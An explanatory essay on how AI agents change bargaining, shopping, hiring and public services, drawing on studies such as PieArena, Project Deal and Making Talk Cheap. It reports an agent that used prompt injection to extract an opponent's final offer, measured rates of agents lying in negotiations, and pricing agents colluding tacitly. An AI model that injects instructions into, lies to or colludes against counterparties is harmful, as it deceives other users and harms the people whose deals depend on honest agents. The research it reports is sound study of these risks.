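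The race also depends on what an upgrade costs. This one moves the negotiated price by $12, so each side will buy it for anything less than $12. If it cost $1, both would still upgrade, but each would lose only $1. Even a small advantage is worth a lot when the stakes are higher. If the surplus on a house is $60,000, an agent that wins one more percentage point of it gains its user $600.

### Finding a better deal

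Now suppose Omar has no car. Delivering the desk would cost Dana $5 in time and gas but would be worth $25 to Omar. Standard agents haggle over the price and never mention delivery. Better agents ask about it, which increases the surplus from $60 to $80. Dana and Omar then gain $40 each, or $35 after paying for their upgrades, so both are better off than with standard agents.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) tested how well AI models find such deals, using exercises from business school negotiation courses. In one exercise, a recruiter and a candidate had to agree on several terms of a job offer. Pairs of trained students achieved 87.4% of the largest possible joint gain on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0% and two of Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. The researchers then added software that tracked what each side seemed to want and planned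 each round. This raised the scores to 97.0%, 90.3% and 86.0%, so the weaker negotiators gained most.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents over the size and price of an order, where only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models achieved 91.0% of the possible surplus and the strongest 98.9%. The weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

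However, the strongest models took more rounds to agree. When the researchers reduced the value of a deal with each extra round, the strongest and weakest groups did equally well. Agents can exchange offers in seconds, so the extra rounds would matter mainly if a person had to approve each offer or someone else might buy the desk in the meantime.

Knowing what the other side wants isn't enough to get a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood it but did not reliably get better terms, because they often made concessions without asking for anything valuable in return. The opening offers largely determined the final deal. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a neutral model that learns both sides' interests in a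 short conversation. Such a model could discover that Omar needs delivery without telling Dana he would pay $100. Both would have to trust it, and critics of similar proposals doubt that a company can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders.

### Anthropic's market for real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Anthropic gave each person $100 to spend and turned the interviews into instructions for the agents. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the people they represented.

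Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. Its agents made 186 deals from over 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

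In the mixed markets, people made about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Opus also got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences in a market where the average price was about $20 and the median was $12. Haiku sold one participant's broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

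The two price effects nearly cancel out, as in the upgrade race. If they are additive, moving both sides from Haiku to Opus would raise the price by only 23 cents. The extra deals are harder to interpret. Opus may have found trades that would otherwise never have happened, or it may have reached a willing buyer before a Haiku agent did.

People with the worse agent didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. These participants could compare their results from all four markets. An ordinary user sees only the deal she got, so she would be even less likely to notice.

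Instructions about how to bargain had little effect on prices. Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to coworkers, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices these sellers had asked for in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. The agents did follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck.

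Short interviews also left gaps in what the agents knew about their users. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already had. Still, 46% of those asked said they would pay for a service like this.

The experiment was small, and the participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which made the agents. The volunteers mostly traded cheap things with colleagues, using money from their employer, and no business was trying to exploit them. Anthropic also warns that it could compare prices only for completed deals, so if Opus was better at spotting good opportunities, the estimates may overstate how much better it was at haggling. Because both models were Anthropic's, the results don't show how agents from competing providers would do against each other.

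### Model size and the seller's role

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes, using real retail prices. They also tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the largest with 64 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) as the smallest. Larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

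The choice of seller's agent mattered much more than the choice of buyer's agent. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across selling models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buying models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, weak buyers paid about 2% more and weak sellers received 9.5% less. Sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage than their prices. If an item costs a seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 9.5% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50.

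Liang and Xu found a similar pattern with newer models. When GPT-5.2 was selling, buyers got 37.9% of the surplus if they also used GPT-5.2 and 35.2% if they used the weaker GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5.2 bought from GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was roughly 17 points higher than when GPT-5-mini bought from GPT-5.2. Using the weaker agent therefore lowered the buyer's share by about 3 points and the seller's by about 14. In the desk sale, Omar would lose less than $2 and Dana more than $8.

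Sellers may have more to lose than buyers because they start from a high asking price and can give away their whole profit. Project Deal, where people sold used belongings, found almost no difference between buyers and sellers. If sellers do have more to lose in ordinary markets, a user has more reason to pay for a good agent when selling a car than when buying one.

### Costly mistakes

In the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 exceeded its users' budgets 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price when the budget allowed it, often because the seller had asked for the buyer's budget and the agent had revealed it. Some weak agents kept haggling until they ran out of rounds, even after the seller had named a final price.

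A generous budget also made agents stop bargaining sooner. Average discounts were nearly nine points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Omar might therefore do better to tell his agent he will pay at most $85, although he would then miss a desk whose owner wouldn't accept less than $90.

A lower limit would also protect Omar from an agent that tries to trick his own. In a competition organized by Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025), one of the agents that won the most value used prompt injection, which is text that another AI mistakes for an instruction. It asked its opponent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised not to look at the answer. If Omar's agent answered "$100," Dana's could hold out for $99. If Omar had told his agent only a lower limit, it couldn't reveal that he would pay $100. The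 agents in the competition all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer agents may resist this trick.

Agents also lie to one another. In *PieArena*, an AI judge assessed how often each model lied while negotiating. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much lower for xAI's models. A user whose agent gets an unusually good price may not know whether the agent lied to get it.

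### Bigger or newer models that bargain no better

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, introduced AgoraBench, a test in which agents buy goods in nine simulated markets. In some markets the seller has a monopoly, and in others the agents may deceive each other. The researchers asked people which negotiations they thought had gone better and used the answers to build a score:

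buyer's score = 1.01 × share of surplus + 0.88 × share of possible price cut + 1.10 × match with the item wanted

If Dana first asks $110 and Omar pays $70, Omar gets half of the surplus. He has also brought the price down by $40 out of a possible $70 and got the desk he wanted, so his score is 2.11. If he paid $82, his score would be 1.76.

Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-4o scored 1.247 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 1.240. Two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, also scored about the same when they bargained over a single product, though the larger one did better when there were several to choose from. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.381, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 1.044. Two agents can have similar scores even if one pays noticeably more, because more than half of Omar's 2.11 comes from getting the right desk. Stronger models gained more when the researchers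 gave them the scoring method as guidance.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLM Rationalis?* that better models do not negotiate better. They had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, but two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. This bias toward the buyer is a weakness in those models, but because each model bargained only against a copy of itself, the experiment can't show which model would beat another.

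*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 more recent models run online stores for a simulated year and bargain with suppliers. Software with fixed rules decided which offers the suppliers accepted. A model scored 0 if it paid the public reference price and 1 if it paid the lowest price the supplier would take. Accepting the first quote scored 0.50. The scores ranged from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7. If the reference price were $100 and the supplier's minimum $60, Kimi would pay about $76 and Opus about $68.

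A model's general ability is an unreliable guide to how well it will haggle. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.7 but scored only 0.662, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which made by far the most money over the year, scored 0.672. Of the 18 models, 16 also showed no clear sign of learning to get lower prices when they reordered the same item from the same supplier.

### Friendly and ruthless agents

In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, participants could improve their agents only by writing better instructions, because everyone used the same model. The agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job in more than 180,000 negotiations. Those with instructions to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one. Those with instructions to be dominant got more from each deal. An agent's average gain is

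average gain = chance of a deal × gain when there is a deal

Suppose a ruthless agent gets Dana $45 of the $60 surplus but closes only half of its sales, while a friendly one gets her $28 and closes 90%. The ruthless agent gains her an average of $22.50 per attempted sale, and the friendly one $25.20. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to care only about winning. Other agents walked away from it so often that it gained little. "Therapist 2.0" did better by building rapport and then using what it learned to get as much as it could.

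The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before every negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered, and when to walk away. But the competition also gave points for leaving the other side satisfied, so the winner was not necessarily the best agent for someone who only wanted a low price. The agents never carried memories of a deal into another negotiation with the same opponent. A landlord's agent that remembered being tricked by a tenant's agent might refuse to deal with it again or demand more next time.

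### Why the results differ

The experiments varied different things. The competition used the same model throughout, so only the instructions could make a difference. In *Agentic Interactions*, results also depended partly on how well people could instruct their agents. In Project Deal, the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. But Claude interviewed everyone the same way, which may have drawn out the important information even from people who would have written poor instructions. Anthropic also looked mainly at whether people asked for aggressive bargaining, and an instruction to "be tough" may add much less than a plan for when to walk away.

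The size of the effect also depends on how much the models differ in ability. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compared some very weak models with strong ones, so a large effect is unsurprising. Two neighboring models from the same company may differ more in bargaining habits than in ability.

Bargaining results also differ between companies' models. When Liang and Xu had two copies of the same model bargain, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. For the desk, those shares would mean prices of $76, $70 and $58. Alibaba's best model in the test, Qwen3-Max, reached deals that captured nearly all the available surplus, but it kept only 27% of that surplus when selling to other companies' models.

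The agents' patience had an even larger effect on how they split the surplus. In a standard model of bargaining, two sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses value with each round of delay. If both know everything about the situation, the side that makes the first offer gets

share of surplus = (1 − b) / (1 − a × b)

where a is its own patience and b is the other side's. A patience of 0.9 means that a dollar one round from now is worth 90 cents today. If Dana makes the first offer and both have a patience of 0.9, she gets 53% of the surplus and sells the desk for about $72. If Omar's patience is only 0.4, she gets 94% and sells it for about $96.

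In the experiment, patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares explained by the factors the researchers changed. A user can set her agent's patience just by telling it how much to mind a delay, even if she is in a hurry herself. But the researchers told each agent how patient the other was. In a real sale, Omar's agent doesn't have to believe Dana's when it says she can wait. And if both users tell their agents to wait, neither gains an advantage and the sale may take longer.

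### When all agents are good

As agents improve, the gap between them in mistakes and missed opportunities can narrow, because no agent can make fewer than zero loss-making deals or find more than all of the surplus. In tests by Liang and Xu, the middle group of models accepted loss-making contracts only 0.6% of the time, almost as rarely as the strongest group. In *PieArena*, several of the best models were too close to rank with confidence when they negotiated over several issues. A user whose agent is merely good should therefore be fairly safe from a disastrous deal.

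Her share of the surplus is different, because it depends on how much better one agent is than the other. *PieArena* ranks models with a formula that, without its corrections for who speaks first and which role each side has, comes to

average share = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference in skill between the two agents. Dana's better agent got her $42 out of $60, or 70%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.85. If both agents improve by the same amount, d doesn't change and the desk still sells for $82. If the difference shrinks by half, the price falls to about $76, and upgrading is barely worth $5. If it shrinks much further, neither of them should upgrade and the race ends.

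It isn't clear that differences in haggling skill are shrinking. GPT-5 was the clear winner in *PieArena* when agents haggled only over price, although its lead narrowed when every model had the extra planning software. When the best models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with one another, swapping which one was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, or between $4 and $11 on the desk. The wide range of scores in E-Commerce Bench also comes from models released in 2026 or shortly before. So good agents probably make bad deals rarer without making the split even.

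People who bargain without an agent may face a larger gap. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 did at least as well as business students who had just taken a negotiation course. Most people have had no such training, and many dislike haggling enough to accept the first offer.

A user with a weaker agent is better protected if she can buy elsewhere. If Omar can get a similar desk for $60 from another seller, he won't pay Dana more than that, and the surplus between them falls from $60 to $20. Equally good agents would settle at $50, and a better agent that won Dana 70% of the surplus would get her $54. The upgrade would cost her $5 and gain her only $4, so she would have no reason to buy it.

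## Markets in which most people use agents

Omar was protected from Dana's better agent because he could buy a similar desk from someone else. When most buyers have agents, nearly all of them can look elsewhere with almost no effort, and sellers have to set prices for customers who compare everything.

### When every customer haggles

Many firms profit from customers who don't pay attention. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of phone companies, whose customers often choose contracts that don't suit their usage. The researchers expect agents to make such profits harder to earn.

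Take the woman whose agent cut her phone bill from $60 to $45 a month. Suppose it costs her carrier $50 a month to serve a customer, including a normal return for its investors. Four out of five customers never complain and pay $60, and the fifth haggles and pays $45. The carrier loses $5 on each haggler and makes $10 on each of the others, for an average profit of $7 per customer. Once every customer's agent haggles, the carrier can't charge them all $45 without losing money. If carriers compete hard, the price will settle at about $50.

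The woman saved $15 a month when few other people had agents, and she saves $10 when everyone has one, so two-thirds of her saving was an absolute gain. The rest was a positional advantage, which inattentive customers were paying for. People who always haggled for themselves now pay $5 more than they used to.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect a benefit that takes longer to appear. If agents consistently choose products that suit their users, firms learn more about what people want and have more reason to make it, instead of spending money persuading people to buy something else.

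### Why prices may still differ

The internet mostly didn't lead shops to charge the same price for the same thing, though many economists expected it to. Shahidi and colleagues suggest this may be because comparing prices takes time, and people's time becomes more valuable as they become more productive. Agents can compare prices without taking much of their users' time, so this obstacle should shrink, but other obstacles could grow.

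Agents notice differences between products that shoppers miss. A shopper who can't tell two $60 coffee grinders apart will buy whichever is cheaper, so neither seller can charge much more than the other. If her agent knows she hates noise, it may work out that the quieter grinder is worth $30 more to her. The seller could then charge $85 for it and still make the sale. She gets a grinder she likes better, but the higher price gives most of the benefit to the seller.

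Sellers may also charge each customer a different price. Suppose a shop pays $20 for a jacket that one customer values at $100 and another at $40. If it must set one price, it will charge $100 and make an $80 profit, because selling to both at $40 would make only $40. If it knows what each customer would pay, it can charge each of them that amount and make a $100 profit. The second customer now gets a jacket, so the market is more efficient, but the shop takes the whole gain. An agent could protect the first customer by shopping as if she were the second. If many agents did this, the shop would stop offering the $40 price, and the second customer would again go without a jacket.

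Shoppers can't easily tell by themselves whether others are being offered different prices. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes an investigation in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one Washington supermarket, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said that it had varied the prices at random without using personal data, and it ended the tests within two weeks of the report. A provider whose agents shop for millions of people could spot such differences every day, if it chose to compare the prices its users were offered.

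Sellers can make prices harder to compare. A carrier might advertise a contract at $35 and make up for the low price with charges for activation, support and extra data. An agent can add up these charges faster than a person can, but it also has to predict how much data its user will need. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to respond to better agents by obscuring prices in more sophisticated ways.

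In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on their chapter, Rothschild argues that much depends on whether agents can communicate freely. Businesses are already restricting agents from clicking through websites designed for people, so Rothschild doubts that this can continue and expects people's agents to deal directly with businesses' agents. Such a market could include trades too small for people to bother with, such as buying articles or data for less than a cent each. But large platforms could keep much of the benefit by limiting which agents may communicate inside their "walled gardens". In Rothschild's optimistic scenario, businesses spend less on getting attention and more on improving their products. In the pessimistic one, they pay for preferred access to customers' agents.

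### When a good letter costs nothing

Easy search helps buyers most when one buyer's choices don't interfere with another's. In a job market, every application takes some of an employer's attention, which leaves less for other applicants.

A tailored cover letter used to be evidence that the applicant could write it and wanted that particular job enough to take the trouble. Economists call this a signal, and it works only if sending it costs an unsuitable applicant more than he would gain. Suppose a place on a shortlist is worth $20 to any applicant. A suitable applicant can write a convincing letter in half an hour, which costs her $10 in time. An unsuitable applicant would have to learn about the work first, which would bring the time to an hour and a half and the cost to $30, so he sends a generic letter. An employer with ten suitable applicants and forty unsuitable ones therefore receives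 ten tailored letters, all from suitable applicants, and can fill a shortlist of five from them.

Now everyone's agent writes a tailored letter for ten cents. The employer receives fifty good letters and can't tell them apart, so a shortlist of five contains one suitable person on average. Because letters are cheap, everyone also applies for twice as many jobs. The employer then has a hundred letters to read, and each application is half as likely to succeed. An applicant who sends fewer letters only reduces her own chances.

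*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) documents this pattern on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. The study covered about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted success. The average number of applications per job rose from 28.9 to 62.7, and each application's chance of winning fell by 55%.

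To estimate the effect of the lost signal alone, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers, who usually charge more, could no longer show their ability. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, since workers saved time writing proposals and employers paid less. Galdin and Silbert did not observe such large shifts in actual hiring.

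*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site's introduction of an AI letter writer in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 51%. Workers who used the tool may have received more replies at first, but the estimate is uncertain and the effect faded after two months. That would make sense if employers still trusted tailored letters when the first workers used the tool. The study found no change in total hires.

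Help with writing doesn't always destroy information. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, in which such help raised the chance of being hired by 8%. Cui and colleagues note that the tool mostly corrected spelling and grammar, and that employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Removing errors may make an applicant's skills easier to see, whereas an automatically tailored letter suggests interest she may not have. But only some jobseekers had the tool, and part of their gain may have come at other applicants' expense.

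Recruiters can also learn to ignore what AI does well. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved weaker applicants' letters without getting them more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that mattered little. The paper also found that recruiters who learned about the AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

### Employers who aren't serious

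Jobseekers have the same problem with employers. In a mid-2023 experiment, Wiles and Horton randomly offered some employers on an online labor market AI-written drafts of job posts (*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, 2025). These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they made no more hires.

Some of the additional employers only wanted to see who was available, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. The posts also became vaguer. An employer might ask for an experienced go-getter instead of a programmer with four years' experience who knew Python and Julia. Applicants had taken a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious, but AI made all the posts about the same length. An early version of the study, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), counted 106,565 additional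 applications to the employers who had been offered AI. In the later version, jobseekers' losses from wasted time were six times the employers' savings.

### How crowded job markets are now

Recruiters handle about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026). HR Dive reports an average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 in 2024. But the recruiting software company iCIMS (2025) counted only 33 applicants per opening in October 2025. Its figure for April 2026 was 31, and applications had fallen by 10% even though there were more openings, according to *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* (BioSpectrum Jobs). The companies behind these figures presumably serve different employers, so some jobs may be swamped with applications while others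 aren't.

AI and a weak job market both contribute to the increase in applications. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) gives the increase since before the pandemic, and also reports that US hiring is close to a ten-year low. People would send more applications in such a market even if they had to write every one themselves. But a weak job market doesn't explain the other complaint of LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, that the applicants all "look pretty similar".

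### What replaces the letter

When cover letters stop being useful, employers look for evidence that is harder to fake. On Freelancer.com, the correlation between workers' review scores and replies from employers rose by 5% after the AI letter writer was introduced. On Upwork, however, ratings came to matter less. Cui and colleagues warn that relying on past work favors established workers over newcomers. City Journal makes a similar point about new graduates, who often have no track record and few people to recommend them.

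Good newcomers therefore lose the most, and past work isn't a very good substitute for proposals anyway. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about workers, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Referrals may reveal more, but only about people the referrer knows.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows how AI can leave able applicants worse off when they try to stand out by sending more or better work. Suppose a reputation for ability is worth $30 to an applicant, and each page of a portfolio costs an able applicant $2 in effort and a less able one $5. Six pages prove ability, because copying them would cost the less able applicant the full $30. The able applicant spends $12. If AI cuts the cost of a page to $1 for the able applicant and $1.50 for the less able one, it takes twenty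 pages to discourage copying, and the able applicant spends $20. Proposals on Freelancer.com did grow from 89 words to 111 on average, although workers spent less time on each.

Vaccari's alternative is evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. But an employer can't supervise a hundred trials, so it still needs a way to choose whom to invite. AI can interview everyone, and about 63% of US applicants have already had an AI interview, according to Walker. Such an interview takes time, which discourages applicants who aren't interested in the job. It also discourages some who are, since 38% of applicants say they have abandoned an application because of one. The interview works as a signal only if applicants can't send their agents instead.

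Application fees would directly restore a cost to applying. If a job is worth $1,000 more to an applicant than her next best option, and she has a 2% chance of getting it, her application is worth $20 to her. For an unsuitable applicant with the same amount to gain but a 0.1% chance, it is worth $1. A $2 fee would deter only him. But according to data Burleigh cites, jobseekers were sending an average of 45 applications a month in May 2025, which would cost $90 at $2 each. People who have been out of work for months would find that hardest to pay. Wiles suggests charging employers instead, perhaps ten cents or a dollar to use AI to write a job post.

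A site can limit applications without charging for them. If a jobseeker can send only five a week, each one gives the employer evidence that she preferred this job to others, even if her agent wrote every word. Her agent then helps mostly by choosing where to apply. Freelancer.com has monthly limits, but they are loose, and members can pay to raise them. In 2023, free members could send 6 bids a month, while those who paid $8.95 could send 100 and use the AI letter writer. A site with tight limits would also need to verify people's identities, because otherwise one agent could open ten accounts.

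### Millions of agents, a few models

Shoppers' agents can also crowd toward the same products, especially if they run on the same few models. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked agents to choose one of eight products for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler were never chosen. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's choices changed substantially. If most people delegated their shopping, a manufacturer could lose many of its customers overnight after an update like that, even if the customers' own preferences stayed the same.

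A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. The researchers' estimates imply that, with eight identical products in two rows, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose one from the top row about 77% of the time. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference. People also favor products near the top of a page, and Rothschild argues that researchers should compare agents with real people instead of a perfect shopper. But a seller has much more to gain by exploiting a model's habit, because millions of copies share it, while people's habits vary.

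Allouah and colleagues had a seller's agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. One round of rewriting clearly increased sales in a quarter of the experiments, and raised the product's market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. With eight products, the average share is 12.5%, so the gain is between a fifth and a half of an average product's share. The buying agents in these tests knew nothing about their users, and personal data would make their choices more varied. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to influence.

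*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. The best models came close to optimal results when the search system gave them ideal options, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. The researchers also tried to manipulate the agents and found weaknesses in models from several companies.

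This bias could cancel much of the benefit of easy search. In the earlier example of phone contracts priced between $30 and $60, the best of ten offers cost $32.73 on average. An agent that asks ten carriers for an offer and accepts the first reply will pay $45 on average, as if it had asked only one. Businesses would also have more reason to invest in fast replies than in quality. A user can reduce the problem by telling her agent to wait for several offers before choosing.

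When agents make similar choices, they do more harm if supply is limited. A watchmaker can make more watches, but a hotel can't quickly add rooms. Suppose 1,000 people need a room for the same conference, and 45% of their agents choose the same hotel, as Claude did with the watch. If the hotel has 100 rooms, 350 people will have to look again, and their agents may all choose the same second hotel. The hotel could also raise its price, which would lead some people to choose other hotels but reduce the savings they hoped for.

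*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studied a small version of this problem, in which three agents share something that only one can use at a time. If each agent independently asks for it a third of the time, the chance that two or more ask at once is

1 − (2/3)³ − 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 7/27, or about 26%

Agents told to be cautious did about this well, with a rate of 25%. Agents that followed recent trends or were optimistic about finding space did far worse, with rates as high as 89%. They reasoned similarly from the same information, so they all turned up together.

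People may adapt better than agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), drivers received a forecast of which road would be busy. Agents built on the same model all avoided that road, which left it emptier. In experiments with 480 people, groups without agents stayed close to an even split, and people who shared the roads with agents increasingly took the one the agents avoided. But people can offset the agents only if enough drivers choose for themselves. If agents send 40 of 100 drivers down one road, the other 60 can still produce an even split, but if agents send 70, the split can be no more even than 70 to 30. Agents would then have to spread themselves out, for example by choosing at random between hotels that suit their users about equally well.

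### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents can keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two shops buy the same grinder for $40 and sell it for $50, and 100 customers a day divide evenly between them, so each shop earns a profit of $500 a day. If one cuts its price to $49, every customer's agent buys there, and that shop earns $900 a day until the other matches the price. After that, each earns $450 a day.

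If the other shop takes a day to respond, the price cut earns an extra $400, which is worth eight days of the lower profits that follow. If the other shop's software responds within an hour, the cut earns about $17 and isn't worth making. Both shops therefore stay at $50 without communicating. Customers' agents make a price cut more tempting because they all respond to it, but fast pricing software can remove that temptation. Private bargaining would help customers, since a shop can't match a discount it doesn't know about.

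Shahidi and colleagues warn that price-setting agents could cause problems like those found in earlier research on pricing algorithms. Bansal and colleagues note that studies of pairs of AI agents have already found collusion. Collusion is harder to sustain when there are many sellers, because one of them is more likely to undercut the others.

The best-known legal case involved shared information, so the coordination wasn't purely tacit. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose rent-setting software landlords used, and treated the company as a party to the coordination. According to Manchon, a proposed settlement from November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' current private data in its models. That restriction wouldn't stop two shops' software from responding to public prices.

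### Matching people from ranked lists

Agents could also make it practical to replace some crowded markets with better-designed ones. In 1962, the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure called deferred acceptance, which matches two groups using each member's ranking of the other. Suppose three people want three jobs:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
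| Lena | Clinic | School | Bakery |
| Marc | Clinic | Bakery | School |
| Nadia | School | Clinic | Bakery |
| Clinic | Nadia | Marc | Lena |
| School | Lena | Nadia | Marc |
| Bakery | Lena | Marc | Nadia |

Everyone applies to their first choice. The clinic provisionally accepts Marc and rejects Lena, and the school provisionally accepts Nadia. Lena then applies to the school, which prefers her and drops Nadia. Nadia applies to the clinic, which prefers her and drops Marc, who goes to the bakery. The match is final and stable, meaning that no person and employer would both rather have each other than their current matches. Marc still prefers the clinic, for example, but the clinic prefers Nadia.

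The side that applies can't gain by lying about its preferences, so Lena needs an agent that knows what she wants, but not one that is good at bluffing. The gap in quality between agents therefore matters less than it does in bargaining. Software also handles the applications, so nobody has to read hundreds of letters in each round.

Shahidi and colleagues explain that few markets use this procedure because people would have to rank too many options, but an agent could rank a thousand jobs from a description of what its user wants. It could also notice preferences the user hadn't mentioned. If a home buyer keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks, her agent can ask whether she cares about light and green space.

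Agents could collect some information that people are afraid to ask for. A jobseeker may not want to ask about maternity leave in case the employer draws conclusions from the question. If every applicant's agent asks every legal question and passes on only the relevant answers to its user, the employer learns nothing about her from the question.

Deferred acceptance reduces congestion, but it doesn't restore the lost signal. If the clinic has only two excellent letters to go on, its ranking of Nadia and Marc will be little better than a guess. The basic version also takes wages as fixed, and errors in an agent's ranking can give its user a job she doesn't want. People have to be willing to take part, too. In a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found that participation was about a quarter lower when people were told that AI would do the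 matching than when they were told that a person would, or were told nothing.

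## Courts and public services when citizens have agents

A court or benefits office usually has to answer everyone who writes to it, whereas an employer who receives a hundred good letters can throw most of them away unread. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that seriously strains the service. The paper counts a chatbot with web search as an agent, and most of its evidence concerns people who had a chatbot write something and then sent it themselves.

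### How a backlog forms

Suppose a city office hears appeals against parking fines. Someone who thinks a $60 fine is unfair has to look up the rules, find photographs and write a letter. That takes two hours, so most people pay, and the office has never had to limit appeals. Now an agent does the same work in a few minutes, and far more people appeal. The office still has the same staff, because the city sets its budget a year ahead and new staff need training.

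If an office's staff can decide 100 appeals a week and 90 arrive, nobody waits long. If 130 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 1,560 after a year, when a new appeal will wait almost 16 weeks for a decision. Hiring enough people to decide 130 a week would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't shrink it. To clear it within another year, the office would have to decide 160 a week.

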